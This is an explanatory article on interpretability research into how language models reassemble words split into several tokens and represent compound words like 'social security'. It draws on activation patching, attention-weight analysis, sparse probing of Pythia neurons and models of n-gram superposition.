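To test for such relays, Busigin and Pinter took a word that the model reconstructed well and replaced the vector at an intermediate position with the vector from the word's badly reconstructed partner. Both words have the same token at that position, so any harm must come from information that had reached the position from the first piece. In five-token words, each intermediate position mattered for only two or three layers, and those layers were about one layer deeper for each successive position.

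Replacing all the intermediate vectors at Layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9 percent in three-token words and 21 percent in five-token words. In the five-token words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each vector alone. When one vector is replaced, the others can therefore partly compensate, which may be why tokens beyond the third add so little depth.

The number of layers needed depends on how far the differing token is from the last position, as well as on the word's length. In three-token words that differed in the first token, the vector at the last position held enough information to close 80 percent of the gap after layer 5. When only the middle token differed, it held enough after layer 3.

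### How a head finds the right token

These experiments do not explain why a head reads from the relevant piece. For one small model, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found much of the answer in the weights, without running the model on any text. They studied the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2's smallest version. The input at position $i$ there is simply the token's embedding $e_i$ plus a learned vector $p_i$ for the position. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$ therefore splits into six terms. Leaving out the normalization factors, it is

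$$s_{ij} = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are specific to the head. The first term depends only on the two tokens, so we can fix the current token and rank every entry in the vocabulary as a possible earlier token. For "iens", head 7 ranks "sap" first and "Al" second, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". It ranks "North" first for "Korea" and "Albert" first for "Einstein". Its top-ranked tokens for "chloride" include "aluminum", "copper" and "sodium".

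Kamoda and colleagues then used AUROC to test whether the scores are higher for pairs that are frequent in web text. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Head 7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads. Head 1 averaged 0.40 because it attends mostly to earlier copies of the current token.

The terms that depend only on position together concentrate attention on the closest tokens. One of them, $b\,p_j^\top$, rises almost steadily towards the current position, while $p_i W p_j^\top$ follows a wave that also peaks nearby. On real text, head 7 attended much as these terms predict, but head 1 attended mainly to the current position because its preference for identical tokens outweighed the position terms.

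A single head thus encodes attention preferences for a great many token pairs, including names and compound terms. The analysis covers only which tokens one layer attends to, not what the model does with the information. It also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining neighboring tokens that are already complete words.

### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve of their models. In each, attention first finished reading from the earlier token, and the MLP layers whose output mattered most lay within or just after that stretch of layers. The depth varied with the way the model encodes position:

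| Model | Position encoding | Gap closed after Layer 1 | Layer reaching 80%: two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

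These figures come from copying the entire residual stream at the last position, in pairs whose first token differs. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. BLOOM resembles the rotary models on short words and the learned-position models on longer ones.

The suggested explanation is that rotary encoding lets a head pick out the previous token in one step. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) supports part of this. Rotary encoding rotates a head's query and key vectors by angles that grow with position, so their match depends on the distance between the tokens. If the vectors line up best at a distance of one, the head attends to the previous token. The paper proves that such a head can put as much of its attention there as desired, and reports one in the first layer of Gemma 7B.

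The proof compares rotary heads with heads that have no position encoding, so it doesn't show that learned positions are slower. Kamoda and colleagues' results count somewhat against that idea, since GPT-2's learned positions already favor close tokens in the first layer. But in GPT-2 XL, a larger version, copying the stream after Layer 1 closes only 2.3 percent of the gap, so attending to nearby tokens early is evidently not enough to combine them at that stage. These heads may spread their attention over several close tokens, which would blur the signal from the one that matters.

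The comparison is suggestive but small, with rotary models from four families and learned-position models from three. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are the most useful pair to compare because they share a tokenizer, training data and type of activation function, but GPT-J is more than four times as large. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would show whether the encoding causes the difference.

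### Predicting failure from an early layer

If early layers largely decide whether a split word will be reconstructed, their activations should already reveal the outcome. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early-layer vectors in each group, and used the difference as a direction:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}} \rVert}$$

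A new word's score is the projection of its vector onto $\hat d$. After layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, this probe separated good from bad splits with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. A probe fitted to words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction from isolated words also worked on new words in sentences (0.91), but less well in deeper layers, where the vector contains more of the surrounding text. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

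The task is easier than predicting the outcome for any split word, because it leaves out the middle three fifths of split words. The probe may also learn which endings tend to fail. Many of the worst splits end in a single letter, such as "show" plus "n", after which the model predicts "ights", as if the word were "nights". No word appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same ending could. Endings are unlikely to explain all of the probe's accuracy, because it rises over the first layers, as information from the earlier token arrives.

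### Names and compound words

Because Busigin and Pinter can test only words that have an unsplit version, their results leave out most names and compounds such as "social security". *Information Flow Routes* and Kamoda and colleagues give some evidence that attention treats naturally split words and names similarly, but there is no such evidence here for the MLP step.

Busigin and Pinter's result for split words may not extend to compounds such as "social security", whose two tokens are both complete words. In one control, they repeated the Layer 1 attention copy on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", measuring success by similarity to the good run's own final vector. The copy closed 6.2 percent of the gap, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure. They take this as evidence that the large effect is specific to detokenization. But the control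 used sequences that need no joining, so it remains untested whether the model treats compounds as it treats split words or as it treats "the cat".

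## What did sparse probing of compound words find?

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied single neurons and compounds such as "social security", neither of which Busigin and Pinter tested. Gurnee's team recorded the activations of individual MLP neurons while seven models processed 21 compound words, then trained classifiers to recognize each compound from as few neurons as possible.

### How a sparse probe works

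An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, so a good score shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. A k-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons. It predicts that the compound is present when

$$b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ after the GELU, $w_j$ is its weight in the probe, and $S$ is the set of chosen neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. A small $k$ also makes it harder for the probe to compute the answer itself by combining many weakly informative neurons.

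The difficulty lies in choosing $S$. Each MLP layer of Pythia 1B, one of the models in the study, has 8,192 neurons, which allow about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on examples with the feature ($P$) and on examples without it ($N$):

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

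Scoring each neuron separately is fast, but it may select several neurons that carry the same information. Adaptive thresholding considers neurons together. It trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats until few are left. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best possible set of $k$ neurons and can prove that no other set is better. The proof was limited in practice because the researchers searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped after 60 seconds, a limit that the search often reached.

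To score a probe, they used examples that it had not seen in training. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is high only if both are high. The scores below use the best layer for each feature and are averaged over all the models and more than 100 features, only some of which are compound words.

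| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simplest method of selecting single neurons does as well as the slowest, so the results don't depend much on the method. But randomly chosen neurons also do fairly well, so a decent score isn't enough to show that a neuron is special.

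Sparse probes did poorly at recognizing particular prefixes and suffixes, and at telling true statements from false ones. On true and false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,000 neurons. Since the method does not find a few good neurons for every feature, its success with compound words was not guaranteed.

### Compounds and their near misses

To build the data set, Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common word pairs in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They dropped pairs in which one word was too predictable from the other, with a probability of 0.3 or more. From the rest, they hand-picked 21 pairs that mean something quite different from the separate words.

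The list includes "prime factors", "living room", "side effects", "credit card" and "social security", which fit the description well. It also includes "federal government" and "clinical trials", whose meanings are closer to those of their parts. A model could capture some of their meaning by representing the two words separately, as it could with "green square".

The plan was to collect 10,000 passages of 24 tokens for each compound XY. Of these, 2,000 would end in the compound, 4,000 in its first word followed by a different second word (XW), and 4,000 in its second word preceded by a different first word (ZY). For "social security", the last two groups would include passages ending in "social policy" and "national security". The published total is 167,959 passages, or about 8,000 per compound, so some of the sets must have been smaller than planned. The probes use only the activations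 at the last token.

The near misses prevent a neuron from scoring well by detecting just one of the two words. With the planned numbers, some simple detectors for "social security" would score as follows:

| Detector fires when | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage ends in anything at all | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| The last word is "security" | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| The second-to-last word is "social" | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
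| Both words match, with errors on 5 percent of compounds and 5 percent of near misses | 83% | 95% | 0.88 |

A neuron with an F1 close to 1 must therefore respond to both words, but it doesn't have to compute an AND. A neuron that added one unit for each word would reach 2 for "social security" and 1 for each near miss, and the probe's threshold could fall between those values.

The seven Pythia models range from 70 million parameters in 6 layers to 6.9 billion in 32 layers, and all were trained on the same text in the same order. In each layer, attention and the MLP work in parallel from the same input, so the first MLP receives no information from earlier tokens and cannot distinguish "security" in "social security" from "security" elsewhere. An MLP neuron could therefore detect a compound only from the second layer onward (layer 1, counting from zero).

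### Neurons that looked dedicated

For every compound, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that each separated it almost perfectly from its near misses. This result alone does not show that early layers contain several neurons dedicated to each compound, such as "prime factors" or "social security".

The researchers then recorded the same neurons on a much larger and more varied body of text and found that these neurons fire for a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. For example, neuron 111 in Layer 1 of the smallest model fires on "factors" after "prime" and on "Coven" after "International", presumably the beginning of "International Covenant".

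In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues had already described neurons in the first MLP layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues newly found that the neurons their probes picked distinguish a compound very well from phrases that share a word with it, while also firing for phrases that share nothing with it. To check that this was not peculiar to neurons picked by a probe, they also looked at neuron 0 in Layer 1 of each of the seven models, and each one responded to a mixture of n-grams. This is only one neuron per model, but the choice was effectively arbitrary because a neuron's number has nothing to do with compound words.

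### Why the strongest examples mislead

Neuron 111 shows that a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. In 10 billion tokens of the Pile's training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher who read only these 20 passages would probably conclude that the neuron detects German words about beauty, and would never see "prime factors".

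The small probing data set misleads in a different way from the other method, which samples only the top of the neuron's range. The data set contains only the phrase "prime factors" and its near misses, the kind of text the researcher already had in mind, so the neuron appears to detect that phrase.

A more robust check is to compute the neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons they had found by probing for the names of different kinds of athletes. Most of these neurons responded to words about the sport in general, and the supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canadian subjects. This check is still incomplete for a neuron that depends on pairs of tokens, because averaging over all uses of "factors" would hide a strong response that occurs only after "prime".

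### Adding up three neurons

A neuron that also fires for many other phrases can't reliably identify "social security" by itself. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that together identify it much more reliably. Each fires for "social security" and mostly doesn't fire for phrases that contain only one of the two words, but each also fires for other text, sometimes more strongly. When the researchers added the three activations, the total for "social security" was almost always higher than for any other text they examined.

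Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Text ends in | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| "national security" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A phrase that A also detects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A phrase that B also detects | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A phrase that C also detects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No threshold on a single neuron works, because each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase, but a threshold of 7 on the sum of their activations works perfectly. The method depends on the neurons responding to different sets of other phrases, so that their false positives rarely coincide. It also helps that a token can complete only one two-token phrase at a time, so "social security" and "prime factors" can never both end at the same position.

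The pattern is also evidence against two simpler explanations that Gurnee and colleagues discuss for other features. The first is that a feature needs several neurons because it is a union of narrower features. For example, "athlete" might combine a neuron for baseball players with one for basketball players, and each athlete would then activate only one of them. But "social security" activates all three neurons. The second is that the feature is a composition, like the green square. This would require one neuron that fires for "social" in general and another for "security" in general, but each of the three neurons mostly doesn't respond to the separate words.

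The researchers repeated the analysis for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B and published a similar example for each, so "social security" is not an isolated case. These layers are also consistent with the activation patching experiments, in which Pythia 6.9B had largely combined the tokens of two-token words by layer 3.

It is uncertain how good the separation is, because Gurnee and colleagues show it in histograms without giving an error rate. Compounds are so rare that even a tiny overlap could make many detections false. For example, if "social security" ended at one token in 100,000, and the summed signal wrongly crossed the threshold at one in 100,000 of the other tokens, the two histograms would look completely separate, but about half of the detections would be false.

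The same paper gives a real example, a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95 on the probing data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest came from section headings.

### Neurons against random directions

The three neurons could also add up to a good detector without superposition if the model had stored "social security" along an arbitrary direction, as in the earlier two-neuron layer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether individual neurons are better detectors than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

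The study multiplied the activations from Layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B by a random square matrix. This produced as many random mixtures as there were neurons, each a random weighted sum of the whole layer. For each compound, the study selected the 100 neurons with the largest mean difference, trained a one-neuron probe on each, and kept the 50 best F1 scores. It did the same for the random mixtures, averaging over five random matrices.

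The neurons predicted the compounds better than the random mixtures did. This is good evidence that the layer's individual neurons matter for these compounds and that the model has not spread the information over arbitrary directions. The researchers think the comparison understates the difference. The task only requires telling a compound from its near misses, and clues in the surrounding text may help the random mixtures do this. For example, a passage about pensions is more likely to end in "social security" than in "national security", and many neurons unrelated to the phrase might reflect the topic.

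Many neurons seem to help represent each compound word. Usually between one and five had a noticeably higher F1 than the rest, but all of the top 50 scored well. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with toy models in which each feature has one main neuron and a tail of less important ones. They suggest that the model may use far more neurons than a classifier needs, because later layers benefit from a wide gap between the signal for a real "social security" and the strongest false alarm. With a narrow gap, a classifier can still succeed, but a later layer would pick up a lot of noise.

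To estimate the number, they measured the probes' logistic loss, which penalizes uncertain predictions as well as wrong ones. As they allowed the probe more neurons, the loss first fell along a power law, with each doubling of the number of neurons reducing it by the same proportion. Beyond a certain point, adding neurons brought no improvement. The loss was generally lower with individual neurons than with random mixtures of neurons.

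The researchers think the bend may show how many neurons the model uses for a compound. This is possible, but the curve measures what helps a probe on one data set. If several neurons carry the same information, the probe stops improving once it has some of them, even though the model may use them all. The data set also contains no unrelated n-grams, so the bend could come before the probe has enough neurons to avoid false alarms on them.

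None of these controls shows that features outnumber neurons, since the study tested only 21 compounds in layers with thousands of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue from general knowledge that features must be more numerous, citing GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons and probably has information about more people than that. The argument is plausible for a model of that size, but it is an estimate about a model the study did not probe.

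### Precision and model size

Gurnee and colleagues report in a footnote that every compound-word neuron had higher recall than precision, which they describe as consistent with superposition. A neuron that many n-grams share should fire on other n-grams besides the compound word being tested, which lowers its precision.

Recall that is higher than precision is only weak support for superposition, because the design of the test would produce this pattern even without any sharing of neurons. Only about a fifth of the passages contain the compound, and the researchers weighted the training so that both classes counted equally, which favors recall. The last detector in the table of simple detectors makes errors at the same rate on compounds and near misses, yet its recall is 95 percent and its precision only 83 percent. The false alarms in this data set are also related phrases such as "national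 security", while the case for superposition depends on unrelated ones.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers reduced the number of neurons in each model's probe from 256 to 1 and recorded the F1 of the best layer. For programming languages and facts about people, larger models concentrated the information in fewer neurons. More surprisingly, for compound words, F1 at each probe size hardly changed between the smallest model, with 2,048 neurons per layer, and the largest, with 16,384.

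If a shortage of neurons were the only reason for sharing them, one might expect the largest model to give at least these common compounds their own neurons. But sharing could continue at every size if, as Gurnee and colleagues propose, models learn features in order of usefulness. Even the smallest model would then have learned common compounds, and a larger one would use its extra neurons for rarer features. Alternatively, the test may be too easy to reveal a difference between models, because many single neurons already separate the compounds from their near misses almost perfectly.

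The researchers also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases. They count this as supporting evidence because they expect the same combination in neurons that detect n-grams in superposition.

### Neurons that track context

In the middle layers, the same study found neurons that seem to have a single meaning. These context neurons respond to the kind of text in the input, such as French, patent documents or a particular programming language. Because this is a property of a whole passage, the probes used each neuron's average activation over the passage. Token-by-token recordings then showed that one neuron in Layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use that word. The researchers also tested whether the models depend on these neurons by fixing one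 neuron's activation at zero throughout the text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 percent on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised it by only 0.2 percent. Gurnee and colleagues still consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, since it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. The French neuron, for instance, also fires on French names in English text.

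The paper reports no comparable ablation for the compound-word neurons, such as switching off the three "social security" neurons to see whether the model became worse at predicting what follows the phrase. The results therefore show that the information is available in those neurons, but not that later layers use it. This difference matters because when the researchers removed individual neurons that seemed to encode a person's occupation or gender, the model's answers hardly changed. The researchers suggest that an earlier layer may already have supplied the fact, or that other neurons carry it too. Either could also be true of compound words.

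### Later work on other models

Gurnee and colleagues studied only Pythia models, all trained on the same data. They thought it unlikely that their findings were specific to these models but did not rule it out. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the compound-word probes on another model family. Busigin and Pinter's experiments come closest, but they examine words split into several tokens, and they test whole model components rather than individual neurons. They therefore don't show whether detecting a compound word is spread across several neurons in other models, as it seems to be in Pythia.

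Sparse probing spread more widely than the compound-word test. Researchers now use it mainly to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They hope these entries have clearer meanings than neurons do. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a version with 35 tasks, none of which involves compound words. The tasks include recognizing a person's profession, the language of a text and the topic of a news story. For each task, the test picks the dictionary entries with the largest difference in activation, trains a probe on up to five of them, and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new examples.

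*Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies the same principle to 113 language tasks. It first divides each entry's activation by its average size when active, so that entries aren't selected just because their activations are generally large. To test a single entry, it uses the activation itself as the score instead of training a probe. Both evaluations measure how well a dictionary isolates a concept, so even a perfect score would not show how the concept is distributed across the underlying neurons.

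The claim that the neurons mix unrelated things has received more attention. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites the sparse-probing study among the work that led researchers away from single neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the observations of neuron 111, which fires for "prime factors" and "International Coven" in different texts, never at the same token.

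## Why can many n-grams share the same neurons?

The three Pythia neurons that together identify "social security" each fire for many other phrases. Sharing neurons causes errors, so it helps a model only if the errors are rare or easy to remove. N-grams are unusually well suited to sharing because two different bigrams can never end at the same position in a text.

### Two kinds of interference

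Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two features is present and it partly activates the other's detector. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and their signals add up.

Suppose a model stores features A and B along directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.3. The raw signal $r$ for A is the activation's dot product with A's direction. A ReLU can then subtract 0.3 and rescale the result:

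| Features present | Raw signal for A, $r$ | ReLU$(r - 0.3)/0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1.43 |

The ReLU removes the alternating interference completely. To remove the simultaneous interference as well, it would have to give the same output for 1 and 1.3 but a different one for 0.3. That requires a function that rises and then levels off, but a single ReLU or GELU keeps rising for large positive inputs.

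The two kinds of interference also differ in frequency. If A and B are independent and each is present with probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-p)$ and both with probability $p^2$. At $p$ = 0.001, that is about one case in 500 for alternating interference and one in a million for simultaneous interference. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to $p$, so as features become rarer, alternating interference stays roughly in proportion to the benefit, while simultaneous interference becomes negligible. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the harm from simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features end up in superposition. In toy models, features are more likely to be in superposition with each other if they tend to exclude each other than if they tend to occur together.

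### Only one bigram at a time

Only one bigram can end at a given position, so two bigrams cannot interfere with each other by ending there at the same time, however common they are. The same is true of n-grams of any fixed length.

N-grams are also binary, so a model can treat a weak signal as interference, whereas a weak signal for a continuous feature could also mean that a small amount of the feature is present. And n-grams are easy to detect from just the current and previous tokens, which can leave a wide gap between the weakest true signal and the strongest false one. Whether a text is in French is binary too, but a model may have to detect it by adding up many small clues, which leaves no such gap.

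N-grams of different lengths are not always mutually exclusive. At the last token of "social security number", the trigram and the bigram "security number" are both present. A bigram can also occur together with other kinds of features, such as its own last word or the topic of the passage. "Social security" is especially common in texts about pensions, so a neuron that represented both the phrase and the topic would often receive both signals at once. It would be much better for the phrase to share a neuron with "prime factors". Attention can also copy information about a phrase to later positions, where information about other phrases may be present too. Exclusivity therefore helps a model detect bigrams, but it does not always prevent interference when the model uses them later.

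### What one neuron cannot do

Alternating interference remains, and some of it is unavoidable for a single neuron, because of the same identity that ruled out a linear detector for basketball players. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of a term for the first word, a term for the second word and a bias, and the neuron fires when this sum is positive. Its inputs for "social security" and "prime factors" then add up to the same total as its inputs for the hybrids "social factors" and "prime security". If the neuron fires for both real phrases, that total is positive, so the neuron must also fire for at least one hybrid.

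To the extent that the two terms add, no neuron can be trained to respond to exactly two bigrams with no words in common. The neuron's nonlinearity does not change this, because it acts only after the terms have been added. The additive form is an approximation, since how strongly an attention head reads the previous token can depend on the current one.

Hybrids that never occur in text don't affect a model's predictions. "Prime security" is rare, but "social factors" is an ordinary phrase, and a neuron that responds to dozens of bigrams will have many hybrids that are also ordinary phrases.

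### Six neurons for twenty bigrams

A group of neurons can avoid this limit. There are 20 ways to choose three neurons out of six, so six neurons can represent 20 bigrams, each with a different set of three. Each neuron belongs to the sets for ten of these bigrams. We assume for now that no word appears in more than one bigram.

For a bigram $B$ with set $S_B$, let $x_B$ be 1 if the previous word is the first word of $B$, and let $y_B$ be 1 if the current word is its second word. Both are 0 otherwise. Neuron $i$ has the activation

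$$a_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{B:\, i \in S_B} (x_B + y_B) - 1.5\Big)$$

and the score for a bigram is twice the sum over its three neurons:

$$\text{score}_B = 2\sum_{i \in S_B} a_i$$

If one word matches, a neuron's input is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the neuron does not fire. If two words match, the input is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which the factor of 2 scales to one point. A bigram's score is therefore the number of its neurons that fire.

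Let "social security" use neurons 1, 2 and 3, "prime factors" 1, 2 and 4, "credit card" 1, 4 and 5, and "living room" 4, 5 and 6. Some inputs then have these scores:

| Input | Neurons that fire | Score for "social security" | Score for "prime factors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| "prime factors" | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| "social factors" | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "prime security" | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
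| "credit card" | 1, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| "social card" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "living room" | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| "social policy" | None | 0 | 0 |

Each bigram always scores 3 on its own readout. Any other bigram from the list shares at most two neurons with it, so it scores at most 2. A hybrid activates only the neurons shared by the two bigrams it combines, which is at most two. Of the 380 possible hybrids, 180 activate two neurons, 180 activate one and 20 activate none. A threshold of 2.5 therefore identifies all 20 bigrams without error.

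Neurons 1 and 2 serve both "social security" and "prime factors" and fire for both hybrids, which is consistent with the limit on single neurons. Neuron 3 serves only "social security" of these two, so it need not fire for a hybrid of them. Any two sets of three differ in at least one neuron, so every bigram has a neuron that separates it from any given hybrid. The identity that holds for sums also fails for these scores. On the "social security" readout, the two real phrases score 3 + 2 = 5 and the two hybrids score 2 + 2 = 4. This is possible because each neuron applies its nonlinearity before the readout adds the outputs.

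If the next layer used a separate neuron to apply the threshold for each bigram, it would need 20 neurons, and sharing the original six would no longer reduce the total. In a transformer, the six neurons could instead add their outputs to the residual stream, where each bigram would have its own direction, overlapping with others. A later neuron that uses "social security" could then apply the threshold as part of its own computation.

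This works only if the gap between true and false scores exceeds the noise from other features in the stream. Here the strongest false score is two thirds of the true one, which leaves little room for noise. If no two sets could share more than one neuron, the strongest false score would fall to one third, but six neurons can form only four such sets, fewer than the six bigrams they could handle with one neuron for each. Larger layers do much better under the same restriction. The 8,192 neurons in one MLP layer of Pythia 1B can form about 11 million such sets of three.

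### When phrases share a word

The design can't use all 11 million sets. If no two bigrams share a first word or share a second word, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows at most 50,000 bigrams. Real phrases often share words. Among the 21 compounds that Gurnee and colleagues tested, "social security" and "social media" share a first word, and "mental health" and "public health" share a second word.

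In the six-neuron design, this can make the network detect the wrong phrase. Suppose "social media" replaces "living room" and uses neurons 4, 5 and 6. The word "social" now contributes 1 to all six neurons, and "factors" still contributes 1 to neurons 1, 2 and 4. "Social factors" therefore activates all three neurons for "prime factors" and gets the full score of 3.

Giving "social security" and "social media" overlapping sets of neurons would reduce the problem, because "social" would then contribute to fewer neurons. A larger layer would also help, because each word could then contribute to only a small share of the neurons even if it appears in many phrases. The general theory addresses how much larger the layer must be.

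### Features around a circle

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the benefit of mutual exclusivity with a different design, which stores any number of features in just two dimensions. It gives each of $n$ features a vector of length $\alpha$ and spaces the vectors evenly around a circle:

$$w_i = \alpha\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{n}\right)$$

When feature $i$ is present, the two-dimensional activation is $w_i$. The detector for feature $j$ takes the dot product of $w_i$ and $w_j$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a ReLU. To recover the features exactly, the right detector must output 1 and the neighboring detectors must output 0. This requires

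$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

For $n = 5$, neighboring vectors are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309. The squared length $\alpha^2$ must be 1/0.691 = 1.447, and the bias is −0.447. The correct detector outputs 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbors receive 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two receive −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0.

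The design fails when two features are present at once. For example, if the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both present, each of their detectors receives 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171 and outputs 0. The detector at 72 degrees receives 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 and outputs 0.447. The readout therefore misses both features and indicates the one between them, which is absent. Bigrams never cause this failure because only one can be present at a time.

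As $n$ grows, neighboring vectors become almost parallel, so their dot product is nearly as large as the dot product of a vector with itself. The difference between the two must still be 1. The vectors must therefore become longer, and the bias must become more negative to cancel the overlap:

| Features on the circle | Squared length $\alpha^2$ | Bias $b$ | Length times bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.447 | −0.447 | −0.538 |
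| 10 | 5.236 | −4.236 | −9.69 |
| 100 | 507 | −506 | −11,400 |

This is why the researchers count the large input weights and strongly negative biases in Pythia's early layers as a sign of superposition. They measured the pattern by multiplying the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias.

Their paper has an error in the formula for this product, which it gives as

$$\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

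This equals the bias alone, which is −0.447 for five features, whereas the product is −0.538. The prediction still holds despite this error, because the bias and the true product both keep falling as $n$ grows.

A more serious weakness, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the circle models superposition in the residual stream. It compresses the features into two dimensions but uses a separate ReLU to detect each one, so it has as many neurons as features. The researchers expect a similar pattern when neurons are scarce. The six-neuron design supports the expectation of larger input weights, but not that of a more negative bias. If each word has its own input, a neuron in that design has 20 input weights of 1, so its weight vector has length $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, compared with $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, for a neuron dedicated to one bigram. Both kinds of neuron can use the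 same bias of −1.5 because both compute an AND. The measured pattern could also have causes other than superposition.

### How many ANDs can a layer compute?

The random-subset construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* computes the AND of every pair among $m$ binary features. It connects each neuron to each feature with probability $p$ and reads out a pair's AND by averaging the neurons connected to both features.

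The bigram "social security" activates every neuron in its average, and other bigrams interfere by activating some of the same neurons. "Social factors" activates only those that are also connected to "factors", about a fraction $p$ of them, and "prime factors" activates about a fraction $p^2$. With 8,192 neurons and $p$ = 0.1, the average for "social security" covers about 82 neurons, of which "social factors" activates about eight and "prime factors" about one.

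Some hybrids will score higher by chance, but very few will reach half the true score. Each of the 2.5 billion bigrams that a 50,000-token vocabulary allows has about 100,000 hybrids that keep one of its two tokens, and a standard tail bound puts the expected number of such cases at about one. A word can appear in any number of phrases here because its randomly chosen set of neurons is the same in all of them.

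The calculation generously assumes that the layer receives 100,000 separate and exact inputs, one for each possible previous token and one for each possible current token. The residual stream of Pythia 1B has only 2,048 dimensions, so these inputs would already interfere with each other when they reached the neurons.

The paper proves general results for both situations, assuming that the inputs are binary, that at most a fixed number $s$ are active at once and that $m$ is large. If the inputs are separate, a number of neurons that grows as $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to read every AND with an error below $\varepsilon$. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a number that grows as $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. Using one neuron per pair would require about $m^2/2$ neurons.

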